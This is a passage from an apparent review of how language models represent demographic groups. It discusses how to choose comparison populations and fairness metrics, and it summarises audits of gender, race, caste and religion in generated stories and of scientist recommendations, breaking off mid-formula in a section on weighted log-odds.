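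The evaluator next has to define the relevant population by naming a group of people and the condition for belonging to it, then explain why it matters for this use whether those people appear. Having accurate data on a group is not a reason to choose it. The paper lists residents, office-holders, citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language, and the people who use the system as options, and it uses residents.

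The allocation rule then divides the characters among the members of that population. If resident $i$ has weight $w_i$, the target share of group $g$ is

$$q^*(g)=\frac{\sum_{i\in g}w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The paper gives everyone the same weight because nobody has defended a relevant difference between them, so $q^*(g)$ equals the group's share of the population. The formula doesn't include occupation, so the target is the same for every job.

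An evaluator who wants to correct past exclusion could instead give members of a group that makes up 10% of the population three times the normal weight. Their share would rise to 25% ($0.3/1.2$), and raising it to 30% would take a weight of about 3.9. The aim of making minorities more visible doesn't determine these numbers, so the evaluator still has to decide which groups benefit, by how much, and whose share shrinks. The paper adds that giving extra weight to every small group would be a poor correction, because small groups are not always disadvantaged and large ones sometimes are.

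The last decision is which data source to use. For gender, the paper uses United Nations estimates of the number of men and women in each country, except England and Wales, where it uses the census. For race, religion and sexual orientation, it uses censuses and surveys. If no adequate source exists for an attribute in a country, the evaluator should leave it unscored there, even if the first three decisions are sound.

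### Residents or office-holders?

The paper gives two reasons against using current office-holders as the comparison population. First, a story about a chief executive can describe the work accurately whoever does it, so nothing in the request requires the character to come from the current workforce. Second, an evaluator who adopts the workforce figure of 33.0% as a target expects models to reproduce the result of several processes without having defended any of them. The paper borrows a model of these processes from Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in which people start with some potential, develop abilities, have those abilities tested or otherwise measured, and finally face a hiring or promotion decision. Differences between men and women can arise at every stage, some fair and some not. The 33.0% figure combines them all, so it can't be used to tell how much of the gap comes from discrimination.

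Kotek and colleagues make a related argument against the defence that models merely reflect society. Women are scarce in some professions partly because of past barriers, and children who absorb the resulting stereotypes may change their interests and eventually their careers. A model that accurately reflects this scarcity can therefore help preserve it.

The most obvious objection is to how the paper reads the prompt. "A chief executive in the United States" specifies both a job and a place, and the people who fit both are American chief executives. The paper uses the place to select a population but treats the job only as a description of the character. It adopts this reading as a premise and acknowledges that the wording doesn't require it. A critic who thinks a story should resemble the world it is set in can choose the other reading and compare the characters with American chief executives.

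The argument from history is also weaker than it looks, because migration policy, borders and past expulsions all shaped the population of the United States, and census officials decide which groups to count. The paper concedes this, but bases its objection to office-holders on how each group relates to the declared use, not on residents having a fairer history. But the declared use excludes reproducing the workforce, so the declaration itself largely rules out workforce figures. An evaluator with a different purpose could reach the opposite result by the same method, and one who disliked a result could change the stated purpose afterwards. Publishing the purpose lets readers object to it but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

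Using the same target for every job can also give absurd results. If the target for American rabbis matched the resident population, 64% would be Christian and 1.7% Jewish. The paper's framework allows different weights here because religion is clearly relevant to being a rabbi. But critics could then argue for less obvious exceptions. The resident population includes children and pensioners, for example, hardly any of whom run companies. A target based on working-age adults, or on people qualified for the job, seems at least as reasonable, and the framework allows that argument. The paper's own benchmark avoids the hardest cases by using six ordinary jobs (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner).

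The argument is a good reason not to use labour statistics simply because they exist, but it gives someone who values realism less reason to prefer residents as the comparator. Since the paper leaves open whether a single correct target exists, it is sensible to publish results for every comparator that can be seriously defended, and to claim a skew with confidence only when all of them show it, as they do for chief executives.

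### From a gap to a claim of unfairness

Suppose an evaluator accepts the resident population as the target, which is 50% women, and finds that 90% of the chief executives a model names are women. According to *Who Should Be Generated?*, calling this 40-point gap unfair requires two further premises.

Measuring bias by comparing a model's output with a population assumes that unfairness in who appears is distance from the right target, which is debatable. Suppose a population has groups of 90%, 9% and 1%. A model that names them in shares of 90%, 10% and 0% is very close to the population but leaves out the smallest group. A model with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% is much further away but includes every group. An evaluator who cares mostly about whether each group is visible would prefer the second model.

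The other premise is that the measured distance is close to the one that matters. Let $\hat p$ be the shares in the sample and $p$ the shares the model would produce in the long run. Let $q_{\text{data}}$ be the published population figures, $q^*$ the target that the chosen rule implies, and $q^\dagger$ the target that would survive a complete debate, if there is one. With $d$ as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

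$$|d(\hat p,q_{\text{data}})-d(p,q^\dagger)|\le d(\hat p,p)+d(q_{\text{data}},q^*)+d(q^*,q^\dagger).$$

The terms on the right are the errors from sampling, from imperfect population data and from choosing the wrong target. Generating more stories reduces the sampling error but not the other two. A benchmark with a million outputs can therefore measure the distance from the wrong target very precisely. Even if all three errors were zero, showing harm would require separate evidence about who reads the outputs and what effect the outputs have.

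### What the benchmark found

The paper's benchmark, AP-Bench, contains 51,840 texts. Six models each wrote 30 texts for every combination of the six jobs, 12 places, two formats and two kinds of prompt. The places were the United States, Canada, Brazil, England and Wales, South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt, India, Indonesia, China, Australia and New Zealand.

The main results cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and come from the prompts that required the model to state these attributes. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the resident-based targets, then from targets that give every category an equal share. Each cell is one attribute for one job, place and format, and the last column shows how much switching targets changed a cell's score on average.

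| Model | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sexual orientation | All three | All three, equal categories | Mean change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
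| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.333 |

The overall divergence from residents ranges from 0.508 to 0.606, which is very large on a scale that ends at 1. Sexual orientation contributes the most. In the figures for all six countries with a target, at least 94% of adults are heterosexual, so a score above 0.9 is possible only if the model wrote hardly any heterosexual characters. With the US figures, a model that made 10% of its characters heterosexual and the rest gay or lesbian would score only about 0.69. Asking the models to state a character's orientation apparently led them to choose a minority one nearly every time. People who ask for a story without mentioning orientation would probably not see this pattern.

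The score for sexual orientation depends heavily on the comparison population. Compared with American residents, a model that made every character gay or lesbian would score 0.93, and one that made every character heterosexual would score 0.03. Compared with a population split equally among four categories, both models would score 0.55.

In the benchmark, replacing resident shares with equal shares for every category changed a cell's divergence by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. The overall averages changed much less because some cells rose while others fell. GPT-5.6's average fell by only 0.068, although its cells changed by 0.355 on average. With a pass mark at a divergence of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the cells (weighted as in the averages) would have passed with one comparator and failed with the other. The ranking of the models changed much less,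 with only Claude and Qwen swapping places.

The paper uses equal shares as a deliberately extreme replacement for resident shares and doesn't defend them as a target. The changes in score therefore show how much the choice of comparator can matter, but they don't measure the error in the resident-based scores. When the paper tried mixtures of the two comparators, all six models scored lowest against roughly one third resident shares and two thirds equal shares, so their characters didn't resemble either comparator particularly well.

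A smaller test compared women's shares in American stories, written from prompts that left gender open, with the workforce. The average divergence was 0.153 to 0.276 from residents and 0.214 to 0.325 from office-holders. These averages differ modestly, but the differences within single occupations were again larger. Switching from one comparator to the other changed an occupation's score by about 0.14 to 0.17 on average. An all-female set is close to the actual workforce for nurses but very far from it for engineers. For chief executives, an all-female set scores 0.31 against residents and 0.46 against office-holders.

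The race results are based on the least data. Only 28 of 60 possible cells had enough usable labels from all six models, and 12 of those were Canadian. Each country has equal weight in the race score, so the two remaining cells for England and Wales account for a fifth of it. But missing labels are unlikely to explain the overall divergence. When the paper assigned every unlabelled character to whichever groups would lower the score the most, no model's overall average fell below 0.470.

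### Gaps in the population data

Even an evaluator who can justify their choice of population is limited to the categories that governments count. The labour figures and the United Nations estimates list only two sexes, so Van der Linden and colleagues restricted their analysis to men and women. This restriction leaves non-binary characters out of the comparison. Suppose a model writes 12 women, 12 men and 6 non-binary people. The evaluator drops the six, finds that 50% of the rest are women, and reports almost no skew relative to the resident population, although a fifth of the characters belong to a group that the population figures don't list.

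Combinations of attributes cause a similar problem. A set of 100 characters could match separate targets of 50% women and 12% Black people without including any Black women. Multiplying the two shares doesn't give a proper target for Black women either. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women held 45.6% of American jobs in management, business and finance, and Black workers held 9.5%. If sex and race were unrelated, Black women would hold 4.3% of these jobs, but the bureau's figures imply that they held about 5.2%. The bureau publishes figures for sex and race combined for broad groups of occupations, but its table of detailed occupations gives them separately, so there is no equivalent figure for chief executives.

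Population figures also go out of date. *Who Should Be Generated?* collected its outputs in July 2026 and compared them with the American census of 2020, the Canadian census of 2021 and a Brazilian survey of sexual orientation from 2019. The effect is usually small compared with the skews in the benchmark. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, 17.6% of workers were Hispanic in the 2019 edition and 20.0% in 2025. A change of 2.4 points hardly matters when a model's share is 17 points too high, but it could create or hide a small gap. Newer figures can have other faults. The 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, and the bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

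Job titles in a prompt may not match official categories. The bureau counts 1.8 million chief executives, so the category must include the heads of many small organisations, while a model asked for a "CEO" may describe the head of a large company. The share of women also depends on how broad the category is. Women are 33.0% of chief executives but 41.8% of people in all management occupations, and an evaluator who asks for "a boss" could defend using either figure. Van der Linden and colleagues had to rename or replace some occupations because the official categories had changed. They doubt that mismatched titles explain their results, since the largest gaps were in jobs with clear names, such as housekeeper and security guard, and their conclusions stayed the same when they excluded the occupations with the highest and lowest official shares.

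Population figures are compiled by country. The benchmark had usable targets for gender in 12 places and for religion in 11, but for sexual orientation in only six and for race or ethnicity in five. China had a target only for gender. Racial categories also differ between countries. South Africa's census counts "Coloured" people separately and Brazil's has a category for "Parda" (mixed or brown), so a single worldwide racial target would have to put people into categories that their own countries don't use. Prompts that name no country are harder still to evaluate, because the evaluator must first decide whether to compare with the population of the user's country, all speakers of the language or the whole world.

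### Hispanic workers count twice

American labour figures count White Hispanic people as both White and Hispanic. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 161.3 million workers outside agriculture, but its figures for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers add up to 186.8 million. According to a note to the table, Hispanic people may be of any race.

Suppose a model reproduces the 2025 workforce exactly but gives each worker only one label, and uses "Hispanic" for every Hispanic worker. Of every 1,000 workers, 757 are White, 127 are Black, 75 are Asian and 200 are Hispanic. The bureau's table doesn't show how many workers are counted in two of these groups, so assume that 160 of the Hispanic workers are White, 10 are Black and 30 belong to other races.

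| | Official share | Share with one label each | Apparent gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.7% | 59.7% | −16.0 |
| Black | 12.7% | 11.7% | −1.0 |
| Asian | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0 |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

The model seems to leave out 16 White workers in every 100, although everyone is there.

Overlap between official categories affects the audit of 41 occupations, in which nearly every profile had only one racial label. The average gaps by group were −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black, +17 for Hispanic and +12 for Asian. If the official categories didn't overlap, these gaps would add up to roughly zero, because each extra Hispanic profile would replace one from another group. They add up to −11. If nearly all of the overlap is between White and Hispanic, it accounts for roughly 11 of the 31 points for White workers, leaving a shortfall of about 20 points, which is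 still large.

The error also varies by occupation. The four official shares add up to 106% for chief executives but to about 133% for cooks. If each person gets a single label, even a model that matched the workforce perfectly would therefore seem to underrepresent White people far more among cooks than among chief executives. In a regression across occupations, this difference could look like a stereotype.

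Van der Linden and colleagues describe the absence of double labels as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. But they explain in their appendix that the overlap in the official figures comes largely from Hispanic workers who also report a race. The 33% figure for cooks therefore comes mostly from asking about ethnicity and race separately, and is a poor measure of how many cooks have parents of different races.

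An evaluator can avoid the problem by using population figures whose categories don't overlap. *Who Should Be Generated?* uses 2020 census figures, in which 18.7% of Americans are Hispanic and 57.8% are White and not Hispanic. If the comparison has to use labour statistics, the evaluator can prompt for Hispanic ethnicity and race in two separate fields, so that a character can count as both Hispanic and White, for example, as a worker can in those statistics.

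## Who appears in model outputs

Labour figures are an imperfect benchmark, but their flaws are too small to explain the largest gaps evaluators have found. Van der Linden and colleagues audited GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium across 41 American occupations. They had enough profiles per job to measure how much the profiles within each job vary, as well as how far their average is from the actual workforce.

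### Nearly one gender per occupation

In the typical occupation, GPT-4 gave 99% of its profiles the same gender. The figure was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral and 89% for Gemini, the most varied of the four. The models seem to assign one gender to each job instead of sampling from the mix of people who do it.

Models usually favor the gender that already dominates a job. Van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of those favored women in a male-dominated job. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in each of the four models' outputs. Gemini accounted for 10 of the 27 reversals. Women were 85% of its software developers, compared with 20% in the workforce. In manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician, the models exaggerated men's existing majority.

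The models differed more on race. In a typical occupation, the most common racial group made up 97% of DeepSeek's profiles, 86% of Mistral's, 79% of GPT-4's and 62% of Gemini's. The share of biologists who were Asian was 87 percentage points higher in Mistral's profiles than in the labour figures, and the share of librarians who were Asian was 82 points higher in DeepSeek's. Gemini's racial mix was on average about as varied as the workforce's, but 96% of its cooks were Hispanic.

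Many of the patterns recur in all four models, even though American, Chinese and French companies built them. Van der Linden and colleagues take this as a sign of common causes, such as overlapping training text from the web. That is plausible, but the audit used the same single prompt for all four models, so the shared patterns could also come from that prompt's wording.

### Average gaps and typical occupations

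The average gaps from the labour figures, such as −31 points for White workers, weight every occupation equally, whether it employs 50,000 people or several million. The −31-point gap is also partly an effect of overlapping categories.

The regressions instead estimate the shift in an occupation where the group's share is typical. The table gives these estimates and, in the last row, the average gaps, all in percentage points.

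| | Women | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | −23.7 | −10.9 | +4.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | −44.3 | −10.8 | +6.8 | +12.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | −17.7 | −10.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | −34.6 | −11.1 | +12.5 | −4.1 |
| One regression on all four | −6.1 | −32.1 | −10.8 | +9.4 | +3.4 |
| Average gap over all occupations | slightly above 0 | −31 | −9 | +17 | +12 |

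A model's four racial shifts don't have to add up to zero, because each applies to a different kind of occupation. The shift for Asian workers applies to occupations where about 4% of real workers are Asian, and the shift for Black workers applies to those where about 11% are Black.

For Asian workers, the average gap is clearly positive (+12), but three of the four models have a negative shift in the typical occupation. In an occupation where 4.4% of real workers are Asian, the fitted curves predict 1.6% for GPT-4, 0.6% for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Mistral and 17% for Gemini. In an occupation where 20% are Asian, they predict between 51% and 69% for all four. Three of the models thus underrepresent Asian people in most occupations and heavily overrepresent them in a few. The overrepresentation in those few raises the average, so the +12 does not reflect a mild surplus across all occupations.

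Even the sign of the shift can depend on the type of regression. The figures in the table come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues also report an ordinary regression. Its coefficients, converted to percentage points in the same way, put Asian workers about 1 point below the labour figure for GPT-4, but 2 points above it for Mistral, 5 for DeepSeek and 15 for Gemini. The shift is then negative for only one model instead of three. The ordinary estimates have wide margins of error, but it's not obvious that they are worse, because an outlying occupation, such as biologists for Mistral, is exactly what a bias probe is meant to find.

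Gemini's shortage of women has the same weakness, because its shift of −7.6 points becomes about +1 under the ordinary regression. The pooled figure of −6.1, which follows Gemini's, is therefore even less reliable as a summary.

The result for Black workers is much more reliable. For an occupation in which about 11% of real workers are Black, the robust regression predicts that less than 1% of the workers in each model's outputs will be Black, and the ordinary regression predicts no more than about 2%. Black workers appear mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's outputs.

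### More women in stories

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* asked models for a story opening whose main character had a full name and one of 106 occupations. Ten models wrote 75 openings per occupation: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Flash-8B, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 in three sizes (2B, 9B and 27B). A name classifier then assigned each character a gender. It agreed with human labels on 98.8% of 3,000 stories, so labeling errors have little effect on the results.

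Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men did so in only five. Men's share averaged 14 to 29 points below the labour figures, depending on the model. Three of the four models in the audit of profiles showed a skew in the same direction, although the prompts were very different.

The order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. The study compared each model's ranking with American labour figures and with a 2003 survey in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. All ten rankings were closer to the survey. Gemini 2.0 Flash put two randomly chosen occupations in the same order as the survey about 82% of the time, and in the same order as the labour figures about 77% of the time. For GPT-4o, the percentages were 78% and 77%. The labour figures combine some jobs that the survey separates, such as writer and author,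 which may have weakened their match with the models.

The study suggests that the surplus of women may come from the training that companies use to make models helpful and inoffensive, including training on human feedback. Its evidence is that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training was common, made 82% of its protagonists men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, training text and almost everything else. Comparing the same model before and after this training would be a much better test.

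All of these models are now old, and providers have retired some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues audited. But the six newer models in *Who Should Be Generated?*, including GPT-5.6, also wrote more women than men when the prompt left gender open.

### German nouns and invented people

Not every model favours women. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) gave eight mostly small models six German prompts that asked for a description of a person, with no hint about the person's job or character. They collected about 334 answers to each prompt. They labelled the gender of each person described by counting gendered words and by having the Mistral Nemo model classify the answer, and kept a label only if both methods agreed.

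German complicates the request because every noun has a grammatical gender. The two ordinary words for a human being, "die Person" (feminine) and "der Mensch" (masculine), can both refer to people of any gender. The last column below shows how often the invented person's gender matched the grammatical gender of the noun in the prompt.

| Model | Women | Men | Match with the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
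| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 7% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 29% | 77% |
| Euro | 70% | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 36% | 80% |
| Uncensored | 38% | 62% | 79% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Occiglot | 29% | 71% | 66% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 28% | 72% | 65% |

Four models preferred women and four preferred men. (Euro and Occiglot come from European projects, Sauerkraut is specially tuned for German, and the uncensored model lacks the usual safety training.)

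The last column makes some of these shares hard to interpret. If each noun appeared in half of the prompts, GPT-4o mini's figures would mean that it wrote a woman 94% of the time for "die Person" and 34% for "der Mensch". Its overall share of 64% would then depend on the mix of nouns in the prompts as much as on the model. Claude's shares would be 96% and 90%, so the noun would make little difference. An evaluator who used only one of the two words to translate an English prompt could conclude that GPT-4o mini strongly favours women or that it favours men, depending on the word.

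Gnadt and colleagues also tested for association, using 457 prompts that each contained a stereotype, such as a person who works on a construction site. Depending on the model, between 58% and 68% of the invented people had the stereotypical gender, where 50% would mean no preference. Claude again wrote few men, and 79% of them were in response to prompts with a male stereotype. A model that nearly always writes women can therefore still place the few men it writes mostly in stereotypically male roles.

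### Caste and religion in Indian stories

Most audits of this kind concern gender and US racial categories. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, studied caste and religion in 7,200 GPT-4 Turbo stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states: Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Odisha and Tamil Nadu. They chose these events because the rituals reveal religion and often caste, even if the prompt doesn't mention either.

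Half of the prompts asked for a story without specifying a religion, and the other half also asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers read all the stories, identified religion from rituals, gods and places of worship, and sorted the castes into the government's four categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, and the remaining "General" castes, which are socially dominant. They compared the results with the 2011 census.

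With the plain prompt, General castes were heavily over-represented in every state. In stories about births, their share was 54 percentage points above the census figure in Uttar Pradesh and 34 points above it in Odisha. In stories about deaths, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Each share comes from 100 stories, so chance could account for about 10 points either way, far less than the gaps.

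Hindus were also over-represented in all four states and for all three events. Muslims are 14% of India's population but rarely appeared. Seth and colleagues suggest a winner-takes-all effect, in which a modest majority in the training text becomes near-total dominance in the stories. They point out that plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims is online, so a lack of material probably isn't the reason. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the suggested effect against the training text. The single-gender occupations in the American audit would fit the same explanation.

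Seth and colleagues then tried to change the pattern without mentioning it in the prompt. They showed GPT-4 Turbo the stories it had already written and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. The results for caste were inconsistent. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another story about a birth reduced General castes to below their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, they remained as much as 43 points above it even with these prompts. For religion, almost nothing changed except in Odisha, where more stories featured tribal rituals. Those stories often called the people "tribal" without naming a tribe.

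The significance tests for these later prompts may be unreliable because they assume that the 100 stories in a set are independent, but the model had its earlier stories in context when it wrote each new one. Labels are also a problem in Odisha, where 18.2% of the stories used caste names that Seth and colleagues couldn't find in official lists or on the web, compared with 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh.

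One result went against their expectations. GPT-4 Turbo wrote far more marriages between castes than actually take place in any of the four states. The researchers' explanation is that the model chooses the caste of each partner separately. If the groups have shares $p_i$, the proportion of mixed couples would then be

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

With shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, for example, 62% of couples would be mixed. Real marriages are mixed much less often because caste strongly affects whom people marry. The observed rates were mostly close to this formula, although it uses population shares rather than the model's own. The prompt may also have contributed, since asking the model to mention caste where relevant encourages plots in which caste matters.

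Asking openly for balance might work better than hinting. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo write stories about 25 groups of occupations, in batches of 24. They told each model how its characters were distributed, asked it to explain why, and put the explanation into a new prompt that requested equal proportions. This improved demographic representation by 2% to 20%. A drawback of the batches was that each story was only one to three sentences long, whereas a story generated singly often ran to more than 800 words.

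### Checking that recommended scientists exist

When a user asks for real people, a model may name someone who doesn't exist. In three related audits, researchers asked models to recommend scientists and checked the names against publication databases.

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B each), Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers asked each model for influential physicists, for experts in a given subfield or period, for early-career or senior researchers, and for people similar to a named scholar. They sent each request three times a day for a month. They counted a recommended person as real if the name matched an author in the journals of the American Physical Society, whose records go back to 1893.

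Most models named real authors more than 80% of the time when asked for influential physicists or for experts in a subfield or period. They did worse when asked for early-career researchers or for scholars similar to a named person. Models were also worse at meeting all the conditions in a request than at naming real people. When Barolo and colleagues asked for physicists active in a particular decade, fewer than three quarters of the people recommended had been active then.

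The check can wrongly classify a real physicist as invented if they never published in these journals. It can also accept an invented physicist who has a common name, because the second audit, at least, counted a match with any author of that name. Some groups share a small number of surnames, so false matches are probably more common for them, which would lead the evaluator to overestimate how accurate the model is about those groups.

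### Which physicists the models recommend

Barolo and colleagues compared the recommendations with all authors in the society's records. Scholars based in the United States make up 30% of those authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. Authors with Asian names are the largest ethnic group in the records, but all six models under-represented them and over-represented White authors. The ethnicity labels were inferred from names, which introduces errors. The models also over-represented men's names and, slightly, women's names, while under-representing names that the classifier labelled neutral.

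All authors are a debatable baseline for a request that asks for "the most influential experts". A perfect answer would name people with unusually many publications and citations, and those people may well work in the United States more often than the average author does. Some of the gap could therefore reflect who is already prominent in physics. The models generally favoured productive and senior researchers, and Gemma 2 chose Nobel laureates for about half of its recommendations.

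Four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five physicists. This result alone is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. In condensed matter physics, the society's largest field, 14% of authors are women, so nearly half of all lists of five authors drawn at random from that field would contain only men ($0.86^5 \approx 0.47$). Repeating the request for a month adds little evidence if the model keeps returning the same names.

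The requests for similar scholars gave clearer evidence that models use the name itself. When the reference was an ordinary physicist with a Spanish name, the Llama models recommended people with Latino names, though a similar name is a poor reason to recommend someone as a comparable physicist. The two larger models also over-represented women when the reference was a woman.

### Parity, diversity and web search

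In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the second audit in the series, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) repeated these tasks with 22 models between December 2025 and January 2026. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Mistral Medium 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They scored each list on parity and diversity. Parity is one minus the total variation distance between the list and the population of physicists. Diversity is the entropy of the list as a fraction of its maximum.

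These two measures can rank the same lists in opposite orders. In a field where 14% of researchers are women, and leaving neutral names aside, an all-male list has a parity of 0.86 and a diversity of 0, while a list that is half women has a parity of 0.64 and the maximum diversity of 1. An evaluator who reports only parity would rate the all-male list as fairer.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked models for lists of 100 physicists with particular demographics, and the example helps explain their results. Requests for a balanced list raised gender diversity but barely changed gender parity. Requests for only women gave the lowest parity, which is unavoidable in a male-dominated field if the model follows the request. Both kinds of request also lowered the share of names that matched a real physicist, and that share was lowest for the women-only lists. Users looking for female physicists are therefore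 more likely to receive names of people who don't exist, or who at least aren't in the records.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made the models recommend different physicists from one request to the next, but these physicists were about as diverse as before. Variety in names is therefore a poor indicator of demographic diversity.

With web search, a model no longer has to rely on its training data alone. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested this only with the two Gemini models. They report in the abstract that search mainly improved technical quality while reducing diversity and parity, but the detailed results are milder. The share of real physicists stayed high and rose modestly in places. Gender and ethnic diversity fell. Parity was mostly stable and declined a little when the request was for people similar to a real physicist. In every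 task, search also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to return a usable list. Search engines probably favour people who are already prominent online, which would explain the loss of diversity, but the audit didn't test this.

### List length, location and the choice of model

The third audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), examined how much of the variation in such results comes from the model and how much from the request. It tested 43 models from 15 families, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and many small open-weight models. Each prompt gave the model a role and a place, such as a PhD student in Japan looking for an adviser, and then requested one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a given subfield. Varying the role, country, prompt language, field, subfield, seniority and list length produced 2,160 prompts. Running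 each prompt ten times on every model took 928,800 queries.

The audit used 6.7 million authors from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, as its comparison group. Physics records were no longer enough because the prompts covered six disciplines, from biology to sociology.

For each score, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues estimated the share of the variance due to each factor $f$:

$$\omega^2_f=\frac{SS_f-df_f\,MS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{total}}+MS_{\text{res}}}.$$

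Here $SS_f$ is the variation between the levels of the factor (such as between countries), $df_f$ is roughly the number of levels minus one, and $MS_{\text{res}}$ measures the leftover noise. Subtracting the noise keeps a factor with many levels, such as 43 models, from looking important by chance.

| Score | List length | Stated location | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender parity | 16% | 2% | 4% | 76% |
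| Ethnicity parity | 8% | 10% | 7% | 75% |
| Parity of publication counts | 43% | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| Parity of citation counts | 42% | 2% | 5% | 51% |
| Gender diversity | 1% | 4% | 3% | 83% |
| Ethnic diversity | 1% | 24% | 2% | 73% |
| Diversity of countries | 9% | 31% | 2% | 55% |

In every row, either the length of the list or the stated location explains more of the variance than the model does. The model mattered far more for technical quality, where it explained 41% of the variance in whether the answer was usable and 37% in refusals.

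The effect of length is partly mechanical, since short lists inflate any distance from the population. The shares also depend on which lengths the audit tried. If it had requested only lists of ten, length would have explained nothing and the model's share would have been larger. Lengthening the list from one name to ten also lowered the proportion of scholars who worked in the requested field by about 42 percentage points.

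Models can differ in whom they recommend even though these percentages are small. The percentages describe variation between individual answers, most of which is noise when a list has one to ten names. If the choice of model explains 4% of the variance, a typical difference between models is still about a fifth as large as a typical difference between answers ($\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$), and it would add up over thousands of requests. Larger models and those with built-in reasoning were more accurate, but they showed no comparable gain in how well their lists matched the population.

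The language of the prompt (English, Spanish or German) and the role made almost no difference to which scholars the model recommended. When models invent people, by contrast, a single German noun can change the result. Perhaps asking for real scholars narrows the possible answers, but the two kinds of study differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Stating a location in the prompt had a strong effect on the lists, even though the criteria never required the scholars to work there. The lists for Japan were the least ethnically and geographically diverse. Scholars were based in the named country more often for Japan than for Germany, and much less often for Ecuador. Low diversity isn't necessarily a fault here, because a student in Japan looking for an adviser may be happy with a list of people in Japan. The apparent reference population, authors across the whole database, is a questionable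 target for such a request.

The lists for Japan also contained the most cited scholars. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to a data error. Databases sometimes merge researchers whose names look the same in Latin letters, so that one person appears to have written all of their papers.

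## How people are described once they appear

Suppose a model writes biographies of 100 engineers, half of them women. Of the women's biographies, 60% mention mentoring younger colleagues and 20% mention an invention. For the men's biographies, those percentages are reversed. This is a framing difference, even though the gender split is exactly even.

In this example, the evaluator already knew which two features to count. Real biographies can differ in hundreds of words, so evaluators usually begin by searching for the words that distinguish one group's biographies from another's.

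### Weighted log-odds

The obvious method, subtracting a word's frequency in texts about men from its frequency in texts about women, favours very common words, as *Classy words*, a teaching notebook, warns. If "the" makes up 6.0% of the words in texts about women and 5.6% in texts about men, the gap is 0.4 percentage points. A word that makes up 0.4% of the words in texts about women and 0.1% in texts about men has a gap of only 0.3 points, although it is four times as common in the texts about women. Comparing odds instead lets rare words dominate, as topica's *Distinguishing words*, a guide to text-analysis software, points out. A word that occurs three times in texts about women and never in texts about men has an infinite odds ratio.

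The standard solution comes from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, wanted to find the words that separate groups of speakers in the US Senate, such as the two parties. Their test adds a prior to both groups, which means a stock of imaginary words that reflects how common each word is in general. Let $y_w$ and $y_m$ be a word's counts in texts about women and men, $n_w$ and $n_m$ the total numbers of words in those texts, $a$ the word's count in the prior and $a_0$ the prior's total. The difference in log-odds is

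$$\delta=\ln\frac{y_w+a}{n_w+a_0-y_w-a}-\ln\frac{y_m+a}{n_m+a_0-y_m-a},$$

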